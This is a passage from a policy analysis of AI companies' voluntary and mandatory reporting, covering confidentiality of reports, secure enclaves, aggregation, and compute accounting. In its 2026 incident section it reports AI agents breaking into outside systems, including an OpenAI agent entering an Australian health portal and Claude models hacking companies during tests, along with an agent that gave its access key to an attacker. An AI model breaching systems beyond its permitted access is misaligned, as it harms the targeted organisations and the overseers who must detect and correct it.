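In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all sixteen companies against these commitments.

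The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators and searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had met each one. Each company got one point or none per indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

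All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Nine of the sixteen showed that they shared information with other companies.

The other fourteen may still have given the government information. Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no public evidence, and they acknowledge that the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some signatories may have been filing confidential reports with the Commerce Department during 2024, when President Biden's order required them for the largest models, but the study would not have counted these. The study does show that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept this promise, because the commitments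 included no way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such a commitment, companies publish an account of what they have done.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure is impossible if, as they also report, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%. A low score may not mean weak security, because a company with good security has reason not to describe it in public.

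On the White House commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Some of those ten develop few models of their own, so parts of the commitments hardly apply to them. The Forum's members did much better on the commitments than in the Transparency Index a year later, probably largely because the indicators differ. About a third of the Index concerns the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, which leading developers most want to hide, while the commitments cover safety work, which the same companies are happy to show.

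The study cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because companies that already tested their models and published the results would have scored well without promising anything.

### Two notifications in 2026

Incidents are a harder test of voluntary reporting than scores, because the company has bad news that outsiders may know nothing about. Two sets of incidents in 2026 turned out very differently.

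Shortly before the European Commission gained the power on 2 August to fine developers, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about recent security incidents before disclosing the incidents publicly. OpenAI's was the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's involved Claude models hacking into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Commission was still in contact with both companies and had not decided whether to take formal action, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express.

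The briefings that Financial Express calls voluntary may have been legally required, because the AI Act already obliged developers to report serious incidents. Even if these incidents did not count as serious under the Act, the companies were dealing with a regulator that could soon fine them over other matters. Officials said only that they had heard about the incidents before the public did, not how long the companies had known.

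OpenAI was less open about another episode, which it called the "wiki incident". Its leaders knew about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company had treated the incident as misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by a model, and not as a security breach. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the statement OpenAI made after Reuters published the story, which said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web counters that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU's code of practice. OpenAI may have told the Commission without telling the public, so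 the incident does not prove that it broke the code. It does show how much disclosure depends on the way a company classifies an event.

The Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal almost three months after it happened. The breach occurred in the early hours of 19 June, local time, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September.

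About 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach. It told the agency 29 days later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after that. Prime Minister Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, and that the agent had broken no current Australian law.

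A legal deadline would have affected only the 29 days before the email was sent. Counting from 12 August, California's 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by two weeks and New York's 72-hour limit by 26 days, although this incident probably would not have met either state's definition. A law could also have named an office to receive the report and required someone to be on duty there, but Australia could have arranged this without a law. Its own nine-day delay is a warning to other governments that want companies to report quickly.

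On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with its first six reports. The framework allows six business days for public reports that are ready and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, and the company intends to publish a first notice of these cases "as soon as possible". Security is a reason to delay publication until the victim has fixed the flaw, but not to delay telling the victim. A voluntary promise to tell victims within a fixed number of days would have helped Australia.

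The European and Australian cases are consistent with a strong effect of legal duties on reporting, but they can't establish one. OpenAI appears to have reported promptly where the law required it and slowly where it did not. Because OpenAI was involved in both cases, a difference between companies cannot explain the contrast, but a difference in publicity might. OpenAI and Anthropic were about to announce the European incidents themselves, so they had little to lose from an early briefing. In Australia, nobody outside OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, and the company had a stronger reason to wait. Developers also sometimes report embarrassing incidents when no law clearly requires it, as Anthropic did when it told the State Department about the visa applications.

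OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI had already apologized publicly, which made this an easy position to take. The inquiry asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. With access to the logs, such experts might have noticed the breach sooner than OpenAI, which took 54 days.

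## Whether an intermediary can keep the information secret

A developer that reports its failed cyberattack test to an intermediary no longer controls who reads the file. At least five groups might obtain it, and each requires a different safeguard.

| Who might obtain the information | Main safeguard | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Contracts, and a rule that the intermediary passes on only totals | A total can give away one company's figure |
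| Foreign states | Encryption, restricted access and few copies | An intelligence service has far more resources than a small non-profit |
| People suing the developer | Court orders that limit who may read the documents | The court can still order the intermediary to hand them over |
| Journalists | Exemptions from public-records laws | An exemption does not stop an insider from leaking |
| The intermediary's own staff | Confidentiality agreements and access only for those who need it | People remember what they have read when they change jobs |

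### Contracts and subpoenas

A private intermediary usually signs a non-disclosure agreement with the developer, which states what is secret, who may read it and for what purpose. If the intermediary leaks the information, the developer can sue, but a lawsuit can't undo what competitors have learned, and a non-profit may be unable to pay the damages. These agreements also normally let the intermediary obey a court order to disclose the information, because a private contract can't override one.

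In American civil cases, a party can use a *subpoena*, a legally binding demand, to get documents from an organisation outside the lawsuit. Suppose the company in the running example releases its model, someone uses it to steal a hospital's records, and the hospital sues. The hospital's lawyers could demand the report of the failed test from both the company and the intermediary. The intermediary could ask the judge to cancel or narrow the demand because the report contains trade secrets. Judges often compromise by letting only the lawyers and their experts read such documents. That keeps the report from rivals, but the hospital can still use it as evidence, and the company may have feared a lawsuit most. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and a non-disclosure agreement does not prevent them from demanding the report.

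A law that promises secrecy may protect only the copy held by the recipient. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Federal Trade Commission wanted a paper manufacturer's own copies of reports the company had made to the Census Bureau. The company argued that census reports were confidential. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the secrecy rule bound only officials of the Commerce Department, which runs the census, and so did not cover the copies in the company's files. Assurances of confidentiality from the president and the bureau made no difference. Congress changed the law the following year to protect such copies.

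California's law on frontier AI has the same gap. It exempts the state's copies from public-records requests but does not mention the copies that developers keep. Such an exemption also does not normally stop a court from ordering a document's release in a lawsuit. A safe harbour would have to cover every copy of the report to remove the fear of lawsuits, and legislators would have to decide whether people harmed by a model should lose that evidence.

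### Public-records requests

Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, so a journalist can't use one to get documents from METR. A public office needs an exemption to keep reports secret. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes one, which the legislature justified by saying that publishing the reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. The act also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It does not require this for incident reports, and it sets no deadline for deleting either kind.

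California may forward incident reports to the federal government, where California's exemption from disclosure does not apply. The federal copy would come under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information.

For many years this exemption favoured voluntary reporting. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, an influential appeals court decided in 1992 that commercial information a company volunteered was protected as long as the company did not usually publish it. To withhold information that the government had required, an agency generally had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

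The U.S. Supreme Court ended the distinction in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for the yearly food-stamp sales of individual shops. The Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer therefore no longer gains stronger protection under this exemption by reporting before a law requires it.

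The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The Justice Department advises agencies to look for one, but accepts that it may be implied, for example by an agency's long practice of protecting similar records. If the agency has warned companies that it will publish the information, they can't later claim that it was confidential. An office that receives AI reports could avoid most of the uncertainty by promising secrecy in its regulations before it receives any reports.

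Training compute should fit the definition easily if the developer keeps it private. An account of an agent breaking into a stranger's computer fits less clearly. A journalist could argue that it describes misconduct rather than commerce, although courts tend to read "commercial" broadly.

### Secrecy in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists these secrets with other interests to protect, including effective enforcement and national security.

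Some lawyers worry that the article protects companies too much. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence, while the authority has to show that it needs the information. The resulting dispute may delay the investigation. He also objects that the Act does not clearly distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

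Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If they fail, the regulator would see the material in a secure facility. He supports this with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a person who wanted to know how an automated system had assessed her credit. The Court held that a trade secret did not automatically justify refusing to tell her, and that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests.

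His criticism is more persuasive for poorly funded national authorities than for the Commission, which can fine frontier developers for incomplete answers. But he is right that secrecy rules need a quick way to settle disputes. Otherwise a company could keep a failed test secret from the regulator as well as from everyone else.

### Sharing among rivals

Competition law limits exchanges between developers because companies that know their rivals' costs, prices or plans can hold back from competing without agreeing to do so. If six developers exchanged their planned training compute and launch dates, each could delay its own model after seeing that the others did not plan to launch soon. A competition authority might treat the exchange as an arrangement to restrict supply, even though some people would welcome the delay on safety grounds.

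An intermediary reduces this risk if it removes commercially sensitive details before passing information on. For example, it can warn developers about a jailbreak without revealing launch dates. But an intermediary that relays each company's plans to the others can help them collude, and calling the exchange a safety programme would not make it legal.

In guidance from the 1990s, written for health care but widely used elsewhere, American authorities said they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than 25% of any figure. They withdrew the guidance in 2023, so an AI intermediary that followed it today would have a sensible procedure but no assurance against prosecution.

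### How METR guards its files

A legal duty of secrecy does little good if staff are careless. METR (2026) described its precautions that February. It sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted, and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows the company. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs.

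New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a room, or a bet on a public forecasting site about something they know from work. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone who hears enough denials can work out which models it can access. METR also records and reviews slips and near misses.

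In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks that tested these precautions. Attackers stole an access key in March and searched METR's systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

Before the March theft, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to require a login. A flaw in software the researcher had written with AI help silently turned the login off. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits for free. METR did not notice the theft at first because it often runs very large tests, and because nobody was paying a bill that would have shown the increase. The separation of staff limited the damage, since this researcher had no access to unreleased models or developers' secrets.

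The separation failed in May, when a bug in a public METR website let outsiders query unpublished records in the database of test results behind it. The database was supposed to hold results from public models only, but someone had included sensitive model data by mistake. Meanwhile, a group that seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, was probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. The group tested the faulty page in passing but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the bug. METR took the page down after a tip-off about the group, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR.

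METR based its conclusion on an investigation it ran with a security firm it hired. The developers it works with saw the account before publication and prompted minor wording changes. Still, METR chose to publish details that embarrassed it. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public websites onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual spending. The attackers in May appear to have been criminals, and as far as the public knows, METR's defences have not been tested against a foreign intelligence service.

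### Staff, copies and retention

An evaluator's staff have skills that developers want, and developers can usually pay more. METR's published policy does not address staff who leave to join a developer. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so an intermediary based in Berkeley can do little to prevent such moves. Former staff still have a duty of confidentiality, but it is hard to enforce. A researcher who knows that one company's new training method failed can steer their next employer away from it without revealing any document or explaining why.

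An intermediary could pay departing staff not to start another job for some months, until what they know is out of date. It could also let each researcher see only one developer's files, but someone has to see all the files to write a report on the whole industry, and that person would be the most valuable one for a developer to hire.

An intermediary can reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer copies. METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic work on the company's laptops, so they can read much of the material without METR storing it. An intermediary that takes copies could delete them after its review and keep only a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. In a later dispute, the developer would produce its own copy, and the intermediary would check that the copy's hash matched the one it had kept. This works only if the developer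 keeps the file. An intermediary also can't delete documents once it has received a subpoena for them.

### The chemical facilities database

A public office can be hacked as well. To reduce the risk of terrorism, the United States for about sixteen years required facilities with dangerous amounts of certain chemicals to report them to the government. Facilities submitted the reports through an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, before 2018, by its predecessor.

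Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into a device that gave remote access to this system. CISA (2024) told the facilities that the intruder had installed a program for issuing commands and used it several times over two days. CISA detected suspicious activity on 26 January and took the system offline.

The database held information that an attacker would want. Every facility above the thresholds had to report which chemicals it held and how it stored them. High-risk facilities also had to describe their weak points and security plans. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists fences, locks, alarms and the location of security features among the possible contents. Facilities had also submitted the names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers of staff and visitors, so that officials could check them for links to terrorism.

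CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the reports or any other data, or had moved beyond the device. The files were encrypted, and the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had. The breach still counted as a major incident under federal law because it put so many people and organisations at risk.

The press reported the intrusion in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, but CISA's letter to the facilities is dated 20 June, almost five months after the attack. New York gives AI developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. A developer that has to report quickly could reasonably ask to be told just as quickly when the recipient loses control of its report.

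The files went back to 2007. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, which ended the government's power to demand new files, but six months later the government was still storing the old ones online. If it had moved them offline, the intrusion would have put much less information at risk. Collecting less information also has a drawback, however. CISA had not collected contact details for the people it vetted, so it could not warn them directly. It had to ask the facilities to do so, and they were free to refuse.

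This is one case, from an agency whose main job is cybersecurity, and METR's troubles in 2026 suggest that private bodies have similar weaknesses. But a legal duty to report adds to the danger, because the database then holds the secrets of a whole industry rather than only those of companies that chose to join, and the companies can't withdraw them if they lose confidence in its security.

### Running a check without seeing the data

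Information is safest if the intermediary never receives it. One way to arrange this is with a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read them. The chip also produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Two organisations can therefore send their secrets to the enclave, have it run a program they have both approved, and receive only the result.

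OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how it worked.

1. Each side put its secret on its own server, with an invented version that the other side could inspect. Anthropic's side had the model and the institute's side had the test questions.
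2. A researcher wrote the test using the invented versions, and stated how the program could use the real ones and who would get the results.
3. Both sides read and approved the code, and could check the attestation to confirm that the enclave was running what they expected.
4. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test and sent the result to the authorised researcher.
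5. The enclave shut down and erased what remained.

The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computation. People spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, even though they were all on the same call. In place of real secrets, the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide. The pilot shows that two organisations can complete the procedure together, but not that it would work for a frontier model spread over many chips.

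In the failed cyberattack test, a regulator could use a list of rephrased requests that the developer never sees, and the developer could keep its model secret from the regulator. The enclave would report only how many requests received working help. The developer could not train its model to refuse those particular requests, and the regulator would have no copy of the model for anyone to steal or subpoena.

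Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a post written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how TEEs could fail. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract its keys. Other programs on the same chip can sometimes infer secrets from timing or memory use. Anyone who obtains the chip maker's signing keys could forge an attestation. She considers the hardware the biggest problem, because outsiders can hardly check how a manufacturer designed and built a chip.

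Whoever hosts the enclave has physical access to it, so a developer hosting it might learn the regulator's questions, and a regulator hosting it might copy the model. A cloud company could host it instead, but some cloud companies are partners of the developers being tested. These weaknesses matter less for an ordinary safety test than for a treaty between hostile states, which is the harder case that Gloria Z has in mind.

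Enclaves also can't replace an intermediary that reads documents. They are used to answer questions both sides agreed on in advance, but the most useful part of an incident report may be something nobody thought to ask about.

### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

For simple statistics, *secure multi-party computation* doesn't require trusting a chip. It lets several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without learning each other's inputs. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, used a form of it to study the gender pay gap. Employers supported the aim but did not want to give anyone their payroll data.

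Researchers at Boston University built a web page where each employer entered its pay totals by sex, race and type of job. The page added a random number to each total before sending it to the university, and encrypted the random number so that only the council could read it. Neither the university nor the council could therefore work out an employer's totals on its own.

Suppose three AI developers used the same method to report compute totals of 60, 35 and 5 units, and the system keeps only the last three digits of every number.

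| | Secret figure | Random number (for the council) | Sum (for the university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 60 | 712 | 772 |
| Second developer | 35 | 981 | 016 |
| Third developer | 5 | 348 | 353 |
| Total, last three digits | | 041 | 141 |

The university has a total of 141 and the council has 41. They subtract 41 from 141 and get 100, the correct total, although neither has seen any developer's figure. More than a hundred Boston employers contributed this way, and the study found that women earned roughly three-quarters of what men did.

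The method keeps the figures secret only while the two halves are kept apart. If the university and the council secretly cooperated, they could recover every figure. A court could do the same by ordering both to produce their records, unless they had already deleted those records. The calculation also gives no way to check whether an employer entered true figures.

### Why totals leak when companies are few

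Even if the calculation is perfectly secret, publishing the total can let one developer estimate another's figure. Once the total of 100 is public, the second developer can subtract its own 35 and learn that the other two used 65 between them. The largest can't have used more than 65, and if the second developer knows that the third is small, it will guess a figure close to 65. The true figure is 60, so a guess of 65 would be about 8% too high.

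Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish business data for industries with few companies. Many use the *p-percent rule*, under which they withhold a total if the contributions of all but the two largest companies add up to less than p per cent of the largest contribution. The second-largest company can estimate its bigger rival's contribution by subtracting its own from the total, and the smaller companies' combined contribution is the error in that estimate.

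Here the remainder is 100 − 60 − 35 = 5, which is about 8.3% of 60. An agency that set p at 10 would require a remainder of at least 6, so it would block the release. Agencies often keep their value of p secret because knowing it would help companies narrow their estimates.

Having more companies doesn't help if one or two of them dominate the total. If six developers use 30, 25, 18, 12, 9 and 6 units, the remainder after subtracting the two largest figures is 45, one and a half times the largest, and the total passes easily. If the same six developers use 80, 14, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the remainder is 6, or 7.5% of the largest, and the total fails.

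The rule also depends on each company knowing only its own figure. That is doubtful in frontier AI, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models and also rent computing power to other developers. A company that knows its customer's approximate use can subtract that from the total too. Publishing the total repeatedly can also reveal a company's figure. If the total rises from 100 to 130 in the quarter when a fourth developer joins, and the others have not changed much, everyone can guess that the newcomer used about 30.

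Counts of incidents may be even harder to disguise. California's yearly summaries must be anonymous, but serious incidents should be rare. If a summary mentions one theft of a model's weights and newspapers have reported one, readers will connect the two.

Agencies sometimes add random noise to a figure instead of withholding it. When a total covers thousands of companies, enough noise to hide any one of them barely changes it. But if only three companies make up a total of 100 and the largest contributes 60, the noise would have to be comparable to 60, which would make the total almost meaningless.

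An intermediary that collects reports from only a few developers will therefore often have to withhold exact totals, especially of compute. It could publish a wide range, wait a year or two until the figures matter less to rivals, or state only that the industry's use had at least doubled. A regulator that needs to know which developer used the 60 units can't find out from any of these disclosures, so it will have to hold and protect the individual figures.

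## Whether the reports are complete and representative

An intermediary that keeps each company's figures secret may still publish a misleading total. Some companies may not report at all, and others may leave out items, use their own counting methods, or lie. A legal duty to report helps a lot with companies that would otherwise not report, but much less with companies that lie.

### Missing companies

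Suppose six developers use 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 and 200 units of computing power in a year, an average of about 67. If only the four smallest report, the intermediary will calculate an average of 25. That figure is too low even though every report is accurate, because the developers that reported are not typical of the industry.

Trends can mislead even more. Suppose all six report in the first year. In the second year all six double their use, but the largest stops reporting. The true total has risen from 400 to 800, but the other five report 20, 40, 60, 80 and 200, which add up to 400. A legislator comparing the two published totals will think the industry has stopped growing.

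The intermediary can avoid this mistake by comparing only the companies that reported in both years. Those five doubled their use, from 200 to 400. The intermediary still has to guess the sixth company's use. Assuming that it also doubled gives the right total in this example, 800, but a company may withdraw because its use has grown much faster than the others' and it doesn't want anyone to know. If the sixth company's use had grown fivefold, to 1,000, the true total would be 1,400, and the estimate of 800 would be little more than half of that.

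Pollsters deal with missing answers by weighting. If too few young people respond, they count each young respondent's answer more heavily. This works when each group has many respondents and the people who answered think much like those who didn't.

Neither condition holds for frontier AI. If only the four smallest of the six developers report, the intermediary could scale up their total by six-fourths, from 100 to 150, but the true total is 400. Changing the weights can't fix this, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest reported figure, which is 40, and the true average is 67. The reason for withdrawing also matters. If the chance that a figure is missing depends on the figure itself, which statisticians call *missing not at random*, the size of the error can't be worked out from the remaining reports.

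For the same reason, the industry's average failure rate in safety tests will appear to improve whenever a company with bad results leaves.

### Europe's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Because the summaries are public, anyone can check who has complied. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

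Developers must use a six-page template covering public and private datasets, websites they crawled, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* quotes the Act's preamble, under which the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not issue fines during the first year. Its guidelines stated that the duty still applied in that period, but the largest developers seem not to have rushed to comply.

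In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content on developers' websites, in model repositories and in technical reports (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers or open projects: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Bria AI. Microsoft had published a similar document for its Phi-4 model, but had not labelled it as the summary the Act requires.

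The researchers graded all five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus family of models, scored 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document scored 33%. Microsoft answered one question about its data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores. The grades are therefore less independent than if two people had scored separately, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

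Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. The Commission had published the template only nine days before the duty began, so some delay was understandable. But Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that small teams had managed to produce a summary, and they suspect that the large companies were using the year without fines to disclose as little as possible.

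The small teams' success is good evidence that the reporting work is manageable, but it doesn't show that disclosure is equally harmless for every company. Bria trains only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose that could harm it, while a company that has scraped much of the web risks lawsuits by disclosing its training data.

More summaries appeared around the time the Commission gained the power to fine. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 in August 2026, and the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80. Two of the three researchers work at the lab, which is based in Dublin. The prospect of fines probably contributed to the increase, but developers had also had more time and released more models, and the group may have become better at finding summaries.

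The published summaries still left out the items that copyright holders would most like to see. Under the template, developers are supposed to name the websites they crawled, but in August the AI Accountability Lab found that none had. Some, including Mistral, had also left out the identifiers of their crawlers, which website owners need to tell whether a company is copying their pages. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic gave no information in its summary about which sites it had scraped.

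The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with it. In another set, it asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models.

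Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients or their countries, so outsiders can't tell which companies without a summary are in talks with the office and which have ignored it.

Developers may disclose more in the confidential technical files that the Act also requires, because rivals and copyright lawyers can't read them. Only the companies and the AI Office can check whether developers do so.

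### When companies count differently

Companies can all report honestly and still produce figures that recipients can't compare. Developers often estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

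Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning adds 10%, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶, so the model exceeds the threshold only if the developer counts that stage.

The formula counts only active parameters, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total and the developer used that number in the formula, it would report 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the correct figure.

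Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models, a developer deciding whether a model poses systemic risk should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data that the public can't access, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

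The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge from the compute that developers must count. It also excludes the training of a parent model used for distillation. If the parent's outputs are private synthetic data, the developer must count the compute used to generate them, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent.

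Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the parent model and any versions that the developer trained and discarded. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, much of the model's ability came from distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the published figure left out the cost of training R1. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could similarly shift work into an exempt category.

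The choice of rules can double the reported figure. The table shows the figure for the model above under both sets of rules, using invented numbers for the project's other work.

| Work | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.6 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.5 | Counts | Counts |
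| Training the parent model | 8 | Does not count | Counts |
| A training run that the developer abandoned | 3 | Probably does not count | Counts |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.1 | Does not count | Does not count if the tests only reduce risk |
| **Reported total** | | **About 11** | **About 22** |

Casper and colleagues' figure better reflects the compute used to create the model's abilities. But if the developer distilled the same parent into ten small models, their rule would add the parent's 8 × 10²⁵ operations to each one. Each small model could then approach the threshold, and anyone who added up the industry's compute would count the same training run ten times. The Commission's rule avoids this, but it could miss a powerful parent model that the company uses internally and never sells.

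Casper and colleagues also propose that developers submit an itemised, auditable report with reasons for each estimate and exemption. This would largely settle the disagreement, because a recipient could calculate either total from the separate items. They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute. Data written by people is expensive but requires almost no computation, while machine-generated data is the reverse, so if there were only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by switching from one kind of data to the other.

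Both sides of this debate have an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, published guidelines in 2024 that would leave out discarded versions of a model. One of the three researchers who criticise those guidelines works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 10.4 × 10²⁴, on either side of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Two companies that both reported 10²⁶ could have used 0.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁶, in which case the second used almost twice as much. This is accurate enough for deciding which models to examine, but too rough for ranking companies that report similar figures.

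Safety results have the same problem, and there is less agreement on how to measure them. Suppose two companies each have a model that gives working help with a cyberattack in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A company that makes one attempt has a 2% chance of finding the weakness, while one that makes 100 has an 87% chance. If both report only whether their model "passed", the company that tested more will probably look less safe. A useful report would have to include the number of attempts and how the testers varied them.

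A regulator can impose one definition on every company it oversees, while a voluntary body can do so only for its members. But the regulator will have to keep revising the definition. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier because training methods change quickly.

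### Checking for false reports

Suppose the company in the running example, which trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, reports 9 × 10²⁵ instead and leaves out the failed cyberattack test. The available checks are much better at catching the false number than the missing test.

The simplest check is to ask the developer for two estimates, one based on the formula above and one based on the number of chips, how long they ran and how much of their capacity was used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap does not prove a violation. A dishonest developer could also invent a smaller dataset and a shorter training run so that both calculations gave 9 × 10²⁵, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot detect this.

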